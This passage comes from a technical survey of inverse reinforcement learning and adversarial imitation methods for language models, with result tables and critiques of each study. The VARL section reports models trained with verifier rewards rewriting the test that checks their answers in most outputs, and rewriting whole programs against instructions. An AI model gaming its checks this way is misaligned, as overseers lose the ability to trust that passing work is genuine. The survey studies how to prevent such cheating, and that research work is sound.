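|---|---|---|
| The expert's answer | 1 | 0 |
| Tie | 0.55 | 0.6 |
| The generated answer | 0 | 1 |

A tie is the discriminator's best verdict whenever it is less than 55% sure which answer is the expert's.

The simpler design would show the discriminator one answer at a time and have it judge whether an expert wrote it. Cai and colleagues found this unstable. Without a second answer for comparison, the task gets harder as the policy improves, and once the policy matches the expert, the discriminator can only guess. In a group of 16 equally good answers, about eight would then get a reward of 1 and the rest 0, and GRPO would raise the probability of some and lower that of others at random. Ho and Ermon's discriminator largely avoids this because it outputs a probability, which settles at ½ for every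 answer and makes all the rewards equal. RARO's discriminator reasons in text and then gives a verdict instead of a probability, which reintroduces the noise.

Comparing answers in pairs gives the discriminator a reference, but it would still have to guess between equally good answers if it couldn't declare a tie. If all 16 answers tie with the expert's, each gets a reward of 0.6, so every advantage is zero and the policy doesn't change. On general maths problems, the discriminator settled at declaring a tie about 70% of the time. The policy's accuracy on test problems was only about 41%, so many of those ties probably involved wrong answers that the discriminator could not tell from right ones.

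### RARO against SFT, DPO and RLVR

Besides Countdown, Cai and colleagues tested general maths with DeepMath, which has about 103,000 problems, and poetry with about 40,000 published poems. GPT-5 wrote a prompt for each poem and later judged whether the model's poem or the original was better. The table gives accuracy on the maths tasks and how often the model's poem beat the original.

| Method | Countdown, 1.5B model | DeepMath, 7B model | Poetry wins, 7B model |
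|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.0 | 44.2 | 1.2 |
| SFT | 40.7 | 42.3 | 5.9 |
| Rationalisation | 12.5 | 48.6 | 5.1 |
| Iterative DPO | 40.4 | 36.9 | 5.1 |
| RL-Logit | 2.2 | 49.3 | 3.9 |
| RARO | 54.4 | 57.5 | 25.0 |
| RLVR | 57.7 | 66.2 | |

RARO beats every other method that lacks a verifier. It achieves 94% of RLVR's improvement over the untrained model on Countdown and 60% on DeepMath. It also uses reasoning differently from SFT. With a limit of 256 tokens, it solved 33.1% of the Countdown puzzles, fewer than the SFT model, but with 4,096 tokens it solved 61.3%. In one puzzle, given the numbers 19, 11, 48 and 6, it tried 19 combinations, noting whether each was too high or too low, before finding 48 / (19 − (11 + 6)) = 24.

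In DeepMath, the demonstration is the known final answer, which is the same information a verifier uses, so anyone with that dataset can run RLVR instead and get better results. The maths experiments are useful mainly for measuring how much of a verifier's signal a discriminator can recover.

Iterative DPO worked much like SPIN, pairing each expert answer with one of the model's own for three rounds after SFT. As with PARED's DPO baseline, the comparison does not test DPO on real preference labels. The expert answers also contained no reasoning, and a correct Countdown solution from the model counted as worse if it differed from the expert's. More rounds mostly made results worse. Countdown accuracy fell from 40.4% to 32.5% and then 32.2%. Poetry results varied widely. With a 3-billion-parameter model, GPT-5 scored DPO's third round 69.8 out of 100, close to RARO's 71.9, but DPO won only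 6.6% of comparisons with the original poems, against RARO's 17.2%. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, DPO's score fell to 10.3 in the second round.

Poetry is the only one of the three tasks without a verifier, so it matters most for the method's purpose. A 25% win rate is 64 of 256 poems. But training was less steady than on the other two tasks, and rewards rose and fell as the two roles gained on each other. The settings may have contributed. For poetry, the discriminator received a reward of 0.5 for declaring a tie, the same as the average for random guessing, so declaring a tie was never better than guessing.

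A later result also suggests that small models may not need a discriminator for this task. In *SoftmaxGRPO*, Hernandez, Koo and colleagues (2026) trained the same kind of 1.5-billion-parameter model with a much cruder reward, the similarity of the generated text to the expert's. They modified GRPO to turn the rewards in a group into advantages with a softmax.

| Method, 1.5B model | Countdown | DeepMath | Poetry score |
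|---|---|---|---|
| Text similarity as the reward | 48.4 | 39.7 | 68.0 |
| RARO | 54.4 | 41.3 | 67.8 |

RARO and the similarity method perform equally well on poetry, and the gap between them on DeepMath is within the margin of error. RARO is clearly better on Countdown, where two correct expressions may look quite different. Hernandez and colleagues list the same RARO maths scores as Cai and colleagues, so this is not an independent replication of RARO. Their result also leaves open whether the similarity method would match RARO at 7 billion parameters, where RARO's poems were much better.

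### Which parts of RARO matter

Cai and colleagues removed one part of the method at a time and trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on DeepMath:

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full method | 41.3 |
| Separate models for policy and discriminator | 39.4 |
| No tie | 38.6 |
| One answer at a time | 36.9 |
| No reasoning by the discriminator | 35.9 |
| No replay of old answers | 35.4 |

Each figure has a standard deviation of about 1.9 points, so the top few rows are hard to separate. The bottom two are no better than SFT, which scored 35.7. Without reasoning, the discriminator eventually declared a tie every time, leaving the policy nothing to learn from. Normally, half of the discriminator's examples are old answers replayed from earlier in training. When Cai and colleagues removed these, the policy appeared to cycle through tricks that the discriminator no longer detected, until the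 discriminator again declared only ties.

The discriminator can also help choose between answers after training. Cai and colleagues had the 7-billion-parameter model write 16 answers to each DeepMath problem, then ran a knockout tournament in which the discriminator voted four times on each match. Accuracy rose from 57.8% to 68.4%. They report 76.9% for RLVR with 16 answers, but a table caption indicates that they picked RLVR's answers by checking them against the known solutions, which would make the comparison unfair to RARO.

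### R-AIRL: a reward for each token of the reasoning

RARO evaluates only final answers. Some datasets also include the expert's working, and *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) uses it to learn a reward for the reasoning. The method is called Reasoning Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning (R-AIRL).

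To keep the discriminator from merely recognising the expert's style, the danger that Sun and van der Schaar described, Fanconi and colleagues sort the examples differently:

| | From the expert | From the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Original traces | Traces that reach the expert's answer |
| Negative | Traces with errors added | Traces that reach another answer |

Both classes now contain examples in both styles. For school maths problems, a program adds the errors by flipping an arithmetic sign, changing a number, or swapping the final answer with an intermediate result. For multiple-choice questions, ChatGPT writes plausible reasoning that ends in a wrong option.

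For each token, given the text before it, the discriminator estimates the probability $D$ that the trace is positive. The token's reward is the log-odds of $D$, so a probability of 90% gives a reward of 2.2, 50% gives 0 and 10% gives −2.2. Fanconi and colleagues compare a sparse version that scores only the last token, an interval version that scores every fifteenth token, and a dense version that scores every token.

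Although the dense version rewards single tokens, it cannot reinforce a good step and discourage a bad one in the same trace. The training procedure averages the rewards over the trace, compares that average with the rest of the group, and gives every token in the trace the same advantage. The dense version therefore replaces one score for the whole solution with an average of many scores, each based on the solution up to that token.

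This may help to explain why the sparse version usually worked best. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model reached 85.8% with sparse rewards and 38.4% with dense ones. Fanconi and colleagues blame the discriminator's errors on individual tokens, which make the dense reward noisy. They tested three models on GSM8K, on the broad exam questions of MMLU-Pro and on the medical questions of MedReason:

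| Task | Model | SFT | R-AIRL, sparse | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1 | 85.8 | 89.0 |
| GSM8K | Llama3.1-8B | 66.6 | 80.6 | 83.3 |
| GSM8K | Qwen3-4B | 76.6 | 90.4 | 91.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1 | 48.5 | 53.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | Llama3.1-8B | 47.2 | 43.3 | 48.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen3-4B | 53.9 | 55.6 | 57.1 |
| MedReason | Qwen2.5-7B | 65.4 | 67.1 | 69.2 |
| MedReason | Llama3.1-8B | 79.5 | 77.6 | 82.8 |
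| MedReason | Qwen3-4B | 67.4 | 68.9 | 71.8 |

R-AIRL beats SFT in seven of the nine settings, but only the three wins on GSM8K are clear. The other four are by less than two points, and each score has a margin of error of about two points. Training with a verifier beats R-AIRL in all nine settings.

R-AIRL also comes close to having a verifier, because it sorts the policy's traces by whether they reach the expert's answer, which amounts to marking them with an answer key. On GSM8K with a 3-billion-parameter model, accuracy was 31% without this step and 56% with it. The added errors changed accuracy by two points at most. Most of the learning signal therefore seems to come from the answer key, and a developer who has one could run RLVR directly.

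Unlike an answer key, the learned reward can score new problems with no known answer. Fanconi and colleagues drew 16 traces per problem and chose the one with the highest average reward. This beat a random choice in 26 of 27 settings, by up to 17.4 points. Most gains were under six points, and the largest raised the accuracy of the model that had collapsed to 38.4% to only 55.7%. Rewards trained on one task or model also helped choose among answers on other tasks. With many samples, a plain majority vote caught up with the learned reward, and a vote weighted by the reward did best.

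Fanconi and colleagues tested whether the reward can locate mistakes in GSM8K solutions. They changed one operator or number in each correct solution and looked for the sharpest fall in reward. With Llama3.1-8B, the interval version's sharpest fall came within seven tokens of the change 86.1% of the time, but chance would give 56% because each score covers 15 tokens. The dense version beat chance by more, with 80.6% against 33%. The discriminator had trained on the same kinds of artificial error, so a model's own mistakes may be harder to find.

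### VARL: demonstrations alongside a verifier

Many tasks have a verifier that checks only part of what people want. A program can test whether repaired code runs correctly, but not whether another programmer would recognise it. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, use demonstrations to supply the rest. In their method, VARL (Verifiable and Adversarial Reinforcement Learning), the reward is

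$$R(x,y)=\begin{cases}D(f(y),x) & \text{if the verifier passes } y,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

$D$ is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that $y$ is a demonstration, and $f(y)$ is the part or summary of the output that the discriminator receives, which never includes the reasoning trace. A wrong answer gets no reward even if it looks human-written, so the discriminator trains only on outputs that pass the verifier.

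The average reward is the pass rate times the average of $D$ among passing outputs. With an ideal discriminator, that average is at most ½ and reaches ½ only when the passing outputs match the demonstrations. If the reward used the log-odds of $D$ instead, their average among passing outputs would never be positive, so a policy could improve its score by failing the verifier more often.

The first experiment was on fixing bugs in Python programs, with 22,000 human repairs as demonstrations. VARL raised accuracy from 50% to 65%, about as much as RLVR did. But RLVR learned to rewrite programs from scratch, despite instructions not to in the prompt, while the size of VARL's edits closely matched that of human edits. In one example, the program had two bugs: it lost a list when sorting it, and it used the wrong symbol for powers. The SFT model corrected the symbol but missed the sorting error.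 RLVR wrote a new program, which was also wrong. VARL fixed both bugs and changed nothing else.

The second experiment was on short stories, with 25,000 popular stories from Reddit as demonstrations. The "verifier" was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which compared each generated story with the human one. That is a preference judgement by a model, so this experiment does not show learning without preferences. GPT-5.5 did the final judging. VARL raised the win rate against human stories from 2% to 22%, slightly below RLVR, but RLVR's stories were less varied, and VARL's mix was much closer to that of the human stories. More than half of RLVR's stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories, and about 30% were overwritten, compared with almost none from people or the other methods.

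VARL's discriminator used Gemini's short descriptions of each story's plot, characters and style. When Damani and colleagues gave it the full text instead, it relied heavily on length, and the policy's stories swung between long and short.

The third experiment used a verifier that the model could cheat. In Countdown-Code, the model returns two files, a solution to a number puzzle and the test that checks it. The prompt forbids changing the test, but a changed test still earns the reward. Under RLVR, the model soon stopped trying to solve the puzzles and rewrote the test instead. After SFT followed by RLVR, it cheated more than 96% of the time, even with a KL penalty. A cheating output can share most of its tokens with an honest one, so a penalty on token probabilities does little to prevent cheating. With VARL, the model cheated about 1% of the time, and its true accuracy rose from 20% to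 60%, close to what RLVR achieved with a test the model could not change.

Multiplying the two rewards instead of adding them can remove the incentive to cheat. Suppose that cheating always passes but the discriminator gives it only a 5% probability of being human work, while an honest attempt passes 40% of the time and is given a probability of 50%. If the rewards were added, cheating would earn 1.05 on average and an honest attempt 0.90. If they were multiplied, cheating would earn 0.05 and an honest attempt 0.20. In the experiment, adding the rewards left the model with an incentive to cheat, but on bug fixing the choice made little difference.

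The rate of cheating is lower than the theory predicts, because 10% of the demonstrations, which came from OpenAI's o4-mini, also cheated. If 10% of the demonstrations and 1% of the policy's passing outputs cheat, an ideal discriminator gives a cheating output a score of 0.10/(0.10 + 0.01), or 0.91. Cheating would then earn a high reward until it became about as common as in the demonstrations. The actual discriminator was evidently not ideal, and longer training might produce more cheating.

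Damani and colleagues also trained with the discriminator alone. On bug fixing, the model learned to make small edits but did not become more accurate, and on Countdown-Code its accuracy did not meaningfully improve. Every demonstration shows the size of an edit, but the discriminator must infer whether the code is correct.

### A larger discriminator can learn correctness

That failure may have had more to do with scale than with the idea. Damani and colleagues used a discriminator the same size as the policy and trained for one pass through the Countdown-Code data, about 117 steps. In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (October 2026), Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues used larger discriminators and trained for much longer on the same task. After 4,000 steps, a policy trained against a 32-billion-parameter discriminator did better than one trained with the verifier's reward.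 It also did better than a policy trained with the verifier's reward multiplied by a smaller discriminator's score, as in VARL.

Reinforced Adversarial Learning (RAL) is simpler than RARO. A separate model, the discriminator, reads one answer and produces a single token, A for a reference answer or B for a generated one. The policy's reward is the probability of A. This is the one-answer design that failed in RARO, except that RAL's discriminator does no reasoning. Two differences may explain why it works in RAL. The reward is a probability rather than a sampled verdict, so it doesn't become random as the policy improves. The discriminator also learns directly from the correct labels, whereas RARO's learns by reinforcement. RAL also pauses the discriminator's training when it gets too far ahead of the policy.

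On four-digit multiplication, discriminators with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters were enough for RAL to match RLVR. RAL also matched RLVR on chemistry problems in which the model reads a molecule's structure in text notation and gives its formula, such as reading CCO (ethanol) and answering C2H6O.

These are the strongest results so far for replacing a verifier, but RAL trained for longer than RLVR, and Bou and colleagues report each method's best accuracy on the evaluation set during training, which tends to favour long runs. The larger discriminators may also have owed much of their performance to existing abilities. A 32-billion-parameter model can probably check simple arithmetic before it is trained as a discriminator, in which case the reference answers mainly train it to use correctness to distinguish them from generated answers. The method would still be useful to a developer with a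 capable model and no verifier.

Bou and colleagues also tested the method on scientific writing, where there is no correct answer to check against. In one test, the prompt asked only for a credible research abstract, but all the reference abstracts were biomedical. The policy learned to write biomedical abstracts without becoming repetitive. In the other, it wrote abstracts for grant proposals to the US National Institutes of Health, given only the title. For both human scientists and a panel of language models, these were harder to distinguish from real abstracts than those written by leading commercial models. This comparison measures resemblance to funded proposals, so a convincing abstract might score just as well even if the proposed experiment could never work.

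## Where else have these methods been applied?

Besides paraphrasing, text-to-image tuning, chat and reasoning, researchers have used IRL to speed up image generation, to copy models whose probabilities are secret, and to work out what a finished model was trained to do. They have also tested it on refusals and synthetic speech. The most useful comparison is with SFT on the same demonstrations, which not every team made.

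### Image generation in fewer steps

Running a diffusion model in ten steps instead of 1,000 saves a lot of computation but makes the images much worse, because the sampler soon reaches noisy images unlike those in training. More SFT does not fix this, because the standard loss trains each denoising step separately on noised real images and so does not depend on what a ten-step run produces.

Yoon, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Diffusion Models with Energy-Based Models*, fine-tune the model on its finished images instead. Their method, DxMI (Diffusion by Maximum Entropy IRL), trains the diffusion model together with an energy function, a network that learns to give realistic images a low number. The negative of the energy serves as the reward $r$, and the demonstrations are the original training images. Apart from a constant, the problem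 is

$$\max_r\;\min_\pi\;\frac{1}{\tau}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]\Big)-H(\pi),$$

where $\tau$ sets the weight of the entropy. This is Ho and Ermon's adversarial problem again, and a charge on the square of the energy plays the part of their penalty $\psi$. The entropy of finished images is as hard to compute as their probabilities, so Yoon and colleagues replace it with a bound that needs only the entropy of each denoising step and a charge for large jumps between steps. Training repeats four operations:

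1. Generate an image in ten steps.
2. Lower the energy of a real image and raise that of the generated one.
3. Train a value network to predict the final energy, plus the costs still to come, from a half-finished image.
4. Adjust single denoising steps so that the predicted cost falls.

With the value network, the developer does not have to pass gradients back through the whole run. The table gives the Fréchet Inception distance (FID), a standard measure of how far generated images are from real ones. Lower scores are better. ImageNet-64 is a large collection of photographs at 64 by 64 pixels.

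| Data | Steps | Before DxMI | After DxMI | Original model with a long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 35.85 | 3.19 | 3.21 (1,000 steps) |
| ImageNet-64 | 10 | 50.27 | 2.68 | 2.44 (79 network evaluations) |
| ImageNet-64 | 4 | 82.95 | 3.21 | 2.44 (79 network evaluations) |

An earlier IRL method that used policy gradients did worse, scoring 4.82 on CIFAR-10 from the same starting model. DxMI's entropy term helped less than the method's name suggests, since the CIFAR-10 score without it was 3.77. IRL was also not clearly the best way to reduce the number of steps. A consistency model, which learns to jump almost directly from noise to image, scored 2.93 on CIFAR-10 with two steps, though it scored 4.70 on ImageNet-64 with the same number. DxMI cannot train a one-step generator, and the developer has to fix the number of steps in advance.

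Bourdrez, Vérine and Cappé (2026), in *Learning To Sample From Diffusion Models Via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, leave the diffusion model unchanged and train a small policy to control its sampling, so this is not strictly fine-tuning. At each step the policy chooses a setting that people usually tune by hand, such as the guidance strength, the amount of fresh noise, or whether to go back to a noisier image. The demonstrations are real images with noise added. A discriminator learns to tell them from the sampler's intermediate images, and policy-gradient updates train the policy to make the two harder to distinguish.

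The learned settings roughly match hand-tuned ones. FID on CIFAR-10 was 2.02 with learned guidance, against 2.07 for the best constant setting, and FID on ImageNet-64 was 2.14 with learned noise, against 2.12. Going back to noisier images slightly improved the ImageNet-64 score with about 52 network evaluations instead of 350, but on a set of face photographs it used more evaluations than the baseline and did worse.

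Bourdrez and colleagues report that training the policy on ImageNet-64 takes up to 18 times less computation than a grid search over three settings with eight values each (512 combinations). A grid search over two settings with five values each would take slightly less computation than their method.

### Copying a model from its text alone

Distillation trains a small model, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. If the developer can read the teacher's probabilities, they can use them to score every token of the student's own answers. Companies that sell access to a closed model often return only text, in which case the usual method is SFT on the teacher's answers, which *SODA* (2026) calls the de facto baseline.

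Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, treat the teacher's answers as expert demonstrations and learn a reward from them. Their method is generative adversarial distillation (GAD). The discriminator starts as a copy of the student with a new last layer that produces a score. After one pass of SFT for the student and some practice for the discriminator, each batch goes as follows:

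1. The student writes eight answers to each prompt.
2. GRPO updates the student, with the discriminator's score as the reward.
3. The Bradley–Terry loss updates the discriminator, with the teacher's answer as the preferred output and each of the student's as the rejected one.

This is close to reward-learning fine-tuning, except that the reward model changes with every batch. The teacher, GPT-5-Chat, answered 200,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. GPT-4o then graded the students on 500 held-out prompts. The teacher scored 51.7 on these prompts, with answers averaging 329 tokens.

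| Student | Before | SFT | GAD | SFT length | GAD length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 | 318 | 438 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 | 320 | 414 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 | 319 | 439 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 | 329 | 372 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 | 320 | 395 |

GAD beats SFT with every student. It also beats SFT on three other sets of prompts, where SFT hardly improved the Qwen models. But GAD's answers are longer than both the SFT student's and the teacher's, and the grading criteria include level of detail. The gains in the table are also largest for the Qwen students, whose answers grew the most. So length probably accounts for some of the improvement, though it is hard to say how much. Human annotators also preferred GAD, with win rates above 50% and loss rates below 30% in almost all comparisons.

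Chi and colleagues also tested two choices in discriminator design. Scoring answers in pairs worked better than classifying them one at a time, as Cai and colleagues also found for RARO. A discriminator larger than the student did slightly worse than one of equal size, whereas RAL's best results on number puzzles came from large discriminators. This may be because a larger discriminator can learn to check the arithmetic in a puzzle, but in open conversation it may only get better at recognising GPT-5's style.

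A follow-up, *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026), keeps the student's older answers as extra negative examples for the discriminator, while GRPO still trains the student on fresh ones. RARO replays old answers in much the same way.

Lee, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Reinforcement and Imitation Learning for Vision-Language Models*, apply adversarial distillation to models that answer questions about pictures. Their discriminator receives the answer without the question or the picture, so it can assess little except style. They therefore add a second reward from a language model that compares each answer with a reference solution. Both rewards are 0 or 1. Each GRPO group includes the teacher's answers as well as the student's, so that the student still has a correct answer to learn from when all of its own are wrong.

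Training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL student with the correctness reward alone raised its average over 14 tests from 69.4 to 71.1. The full method raised it to 75.1 with one teacher and 76.2 with two. Adding imitation to reinforcement learning evidently helped here, but it is less clear how much of the gain came from the discriminator, because the run with the correctness reward alone also lacked the teacher's answers in its groups.

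### Recovering the reward behind a trained model

IRL can also be run on an already fine-tuned model to find out what its training rewarded. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) tried this on two small Pythia models whose true reward they knew, because they had made the models less toxic using RLHF with a toxicity classifier as the reward. They treated the non-toxic outputs as expert demonstrations and the toxic outputs of the original model as the worse alternative. They then used max-margin IRL to fit a reward that is a weighted sum of the original model's internal activations.

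The recovered rewards separated toxic from non-toxic comments with 84.15% accuracy for the 70-million-parameter model and 88.52% for the 410-million-parameter model, although the paper's abstract gives a maximum of 85%. When RLHF had gone badly, accuracy for the smaller model fell to 50%, no better than guessing, so the method can at least detect a failed training run.

However, accuracy at spotting toxicity is weak evidence that the method recovered the model's own reward. The main experiment also used 1,500 comments that people had labelled as toxic or not, and an ordinary classifier could have learned to spot toxicity from those labels without any RLHF model. As a further check, Joselowitz and colleagues trained new models on the recovered rewards. With the smaller model, the share of toxic outputs fell from 12.4% to 6.2%, about the same as with the true reward. With the larger one, it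 fell only from 23.7% to 22.3%, but the true reward did no better, so the similar result is little evidence that the method recovered that reward.

The harder problem is the degeneracy that Ng and Russell described, in which different rewards lead to the same policy. For example, one reward might give toxic answers −10 and clean answers 0, while another gives them 0 and 10. The two differ only by a constant, so they lead to the same policy, but a person reading the first would conclude that training punished toxic answers, and a person reading the second that it rewarded clean ones. Joselowitz and colleagues encountered this problem in practice. Of 60 rewards saved during one training run, they show eight that classified text about equally well, though some mainly penalised toxic text and others mainly rewarded clean text.

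They regard the variety of rewards as a strength because it might reflect the variety of human preferences. That seems doubtful, since the rewards came from successive stages of a single run on the same data. Someone inspecting the rewards can trust what the well-fitting ones have in common, such as ranking clean text above toxic text, but the data doesn't show which is right where they differ.

In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) try to narrow the choice of rewards. They compare outputs from before and after RLHF and give extra weight to failures, the pairs that the current reward ranks wrongly or barely separates. For those pairs they require a wider margin, or a more decisive probability in the maximum-entropy version. They prove that these added constraints leave fewer rewards that fit.

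But a smaller set is only better if it still contains the true reward. If the fine-tuned model writes the more toxic of two answers, requiring that answer to score higher by some margin rules out the true reward. The results suggest that something like this may happen. The F1 score measures how well a reward detects toxicity, with a maximum of 1. The distance to the true reward ignores differences of scale and constant shifts, and ranges from 0 (a perfect match) to 2.

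| Maximum-entropy IRL | F1 | Distance to the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs weighted equally | 0.760 | 0.709 |
| Extra weight on failures found with toxicity labels | 0.757 | 0.628 |
| Extra weight on failures found by a small or negative margin | 0.802 | 0.822 |

The version that classifies best recovers a reward further from the true one than ordinary IRL does. Patel and colleagues write that this version has the lowest distance, but their figures contradict this. Distance matters more than F1 for inspecting a model, and only the version that uses toxicity labels reduces it. An inspector who doesn't yet know what the model was trained for would not have these labels.

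The failure-aware reward does better as a training signal. A model retrained on it produced toxic text about 6% of the time, compared with 9% for ordinary IRL and 4% for the true reward. All the models in these two papers have fewer than 500 million parameters.

### Learning to refuse from single demonstrations

Zeng and colleagues' reward model, which was trained on ordinary dialogues, performed no better than chance on safety. Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2025) created safety demonstrations in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Reward Scaling for LLM Alignment*. They collected 1,000 harmful requests in each of seven categories, such as insults, crime and privacy, and had the language model itself write a few short reasoning steps and a refusal for each request. They used maximum-likelihood IRL to learn one reward model per category from these demonstrations, then trained the policy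 with GRPO, keeping the reward models fixed.

Their method, DR-IRL, also multiplies each advantage by a weight for the difficulty of the prompt. If $\delta$ is one minus the similarity between the demonstration and the model's current answer, and $\bar\delta$ is its average over the category, the first factor of the weight is

$$\frac{\sigma(\delta)}{\sigma(\bar\delta)}.$$

Prompts where the model is furthest from the demonstration therefore count more, although the paper calls these the easier ones in one place. A second factor depends on the average reward gap and is the same for every prompt in a category.

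The table compares the methods on StrongReject, which gives answers to harmful requests under jailbreak attacks a score from 0 to 1, and on school mathematics as a check on usefulness. STAIR is a rival method that also rewards safe reasoning.

| Method | StrongReject, Llama-3.1-8B | StrongReject, Qwen-2-7B | Maths, Llama | Maths, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.41 | 0.38 | 85.6 | 87.5 |
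| SFT | 0.47 | 0.50 | 72.0 | 82.3 |
| DPO | 0.51 | 0.50 | 84.2 | 81.4 |
| GRPO with a conventional reward | 0.81 | 0.52 | 82.4 | 82.9 |
| STAIR | 0.88 | 0.85 | 87.6 | 85.8 |
| IRL, no scaling | 0.89 | 0.60 | 87.1 | 87.1 |
| DR-IRL | 0.94 | 0.88 | 88.1 | 89.7 |

IRL improved safety without the loss in mathematics that SFT caused. But Cheng and colleagues trained the baselines on different data, so the table does not show whether the result came from IRL or from the 7,000 refusals. The obvious test would have been SFT on the same refusals, since SFT produced much of the benefit in the image experiments.

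The effect of the scaling is also puzzling. For $\delta$ between 0 and 1, $\sigma(\delta)$ ranges only from 0.50 to 0.73, so within a category the heaviest prompt has less than 1.5 times the weight of the lightest. Such a mild change could plausibly produce a gain of four or five points on Llama, but a jump from 0.60 to 0.88 on Qwen is much harder to explain.

### Speech, music and robots

Preference labels are hard to collect for speech aimed at older listeners, because older adults tire quickly in listening tests. In *Imitation Learning for Elder-Facing Speech Synthesis*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked hospital staff to record 125 Cantonese texts twice, once as they would speak to an older person and once like a newsreader. After SFT on the elder-directed recordings, they trained a reward model to score that style above neutral speech and ran GRPO. A speech recogniser supplied a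 second reward for pronunciation. They combined the two rewards with a harmonic mean, which stays low if either reward is low. For example, scores of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.5.

Eight people aged 66 to 83 then rated the results from 1 to 5:

| Version | Rating | Average length | Of which silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital staff | 3.45 | 19.3 s | 5.4 s |
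| Starting model | 2.53 | 14.5 s | 3.4 s |
| SFT | 3.55 | 19.6 s | 5.4 s |
| GRPO, fixed reward model | 2.70 | 27.6 s | 11.5 s |
| GRPO, updated reward model | 3.78 | 19.6 s | 5.4 s |

The staff spoke slowly, and the model trained on the fixed reward exaggerated this with long pauses. The pronunciation check did not prevent them. Han and colleagues corrected the problem by adding the model's own speech to the reward model's training data, ranked above the neutral recordings and below the expert ones. The final model was also trained on 5,000 more sentences. Its lead over SFT is small given a panel of eight, and the 95% intervals overlap.

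In music, *Adaptive Accompaniment with ReaLchords* (2025) similarly fine-tunes a pretrained accompaniment model by reinforcement learning, using reward models that need no preference labels. In a listening test, those reward models agreed well with human preferences. In robotics, *TAD* (2026) distils policies that turn camera images and instructions into movements. The student policy learns from a fixed set of the teacher's recorded movements, with a reward based on observed features of the robot.

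### Use in production

None of the experiments above trained a leading developer's production model. Sun and van der Schaar report in their 2025 survey that preference data remains the most widely used form of subjective feedback, and the standard recipes that Lambert and *WildTrace* describe have no separate IRL stage. Developers could still be using IRL privately, since they can train a discriminator on demonstrations without disclosing it.

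## Why should training on the model's own samples help at all?

Many of the methods that beat SFT sample from the policy during training. With a verifier, this helps because each verdict gives new information about which outputs are correct. A learned reward adds no such information, because its scores for fresh samples depend only on the pairs or demonstrations it was trained on and the pretrained network it started from, which is often the policy's own starting point. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) explains the problem using the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory which says that nothing computed from a dataset can contain more information about the dataset's source than the dataset itself. Fitting a reward model can therefore lose some of what the raters expressed, and sampling from the policy can't recover it. DPO does worse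 than RLHF in most comparisons, even though it fits the policy directly to the same pairs and so should do at least as well by this argument.

### Assumptions under which the reward model changes nothing

Swamy and colleagues prove that under ideal conditions the two routes end at the same policy. Suppose that training always finds the exact optimum, and that the reward model and the policy can express the same set of rewards, counting a policy's log probability as the reward it expresses. Leave out the reference model, so that the second stage of RLHF maximises reward plus entropy. The argument then takes two steps:

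1. The first stage of RLHF minimises the Bradley–Terry loss over the set of rewards. Fitting the policy directly minimises the same loss over the same set, so both find the same function, $\hat r(x,y)=\log\hat\pi(y\mid x)$.
2. The second stage of RLHF finds the best policy for $\hat r$, which is $e^{\hat r}/Z$. Since $e^{\hat r}$ is $\hat\pi$, whose probabilities already sum to one, $Z=1$ and the best policy is $\hat\pi$.

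With a reference model, RLHF and DPO agree in the same way if the policy network can also represent the ideal solutions. Neither result depends on how many preference pairs there are or which outputs they cover. For demonstrations, Swamy and colleagues prove that SPIN with a plain margin has the same expected gradient as SFT, because the gradients of fresh samples average to zero.

### The same pairs, used online and offline

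They then ran a comparison that comes close to these conditions. Pythia models learned to summarise Reddit posts from about 93,000 human preference pairs. The reward model and the DPO policy started from the same SFT model and trained on the same pairs, and their networks differed only in the last layer. For online DPO, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst formed a new pair. The loss was the same as in ordinary DPO. A later version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* gives the percentage of posts for which GPT-4o preferred the model's summary to a human one:

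| Training | 1.4B model | 2.8B model |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 26.2 | 30.5 |
| DPO | 49.7 | 54.9 |
| DPO, two passes | 52.2 | |
| Online DPO, started from SFT | 56.1 | 60.8 |
| Online DPO, started from DPO | 59.3 | 59.4 |

Online training wins even when ordinary DPO gets a second pass, and it improves a policy that has already learned from the same pairs. Swamy and colleagues give evidence against three explanations:

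| Explanation | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Offline DPO strays too far from the reference model | Both versions used the same regularisation, and in earlier work an added KL penalty did not fully close the gap |
| Extra samples make the optimum easier to find | Nearly tripling the prompts for online DPO barely changed the win rate |
| Reward models can use more varied data than policies can | Online DPO still improved the DPO policy when the SFT model had written every training pair |

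They also doubt that fresh samples are valuable in themselves, because the reward model that labels them was trained only on the old pairs.

Another common explanation is that reward models generalise better than policies to unfamiliar outputs. The experiments support this, since the ordinary reward model was better than DPO's implicit reward at choosing the best of several new summaries. But it was also better on held-out pairs from the same source as the training data, so its advantage is not limited to unfamiliar outputs and still needs explaining.

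### Checking may be easier to learn than generating

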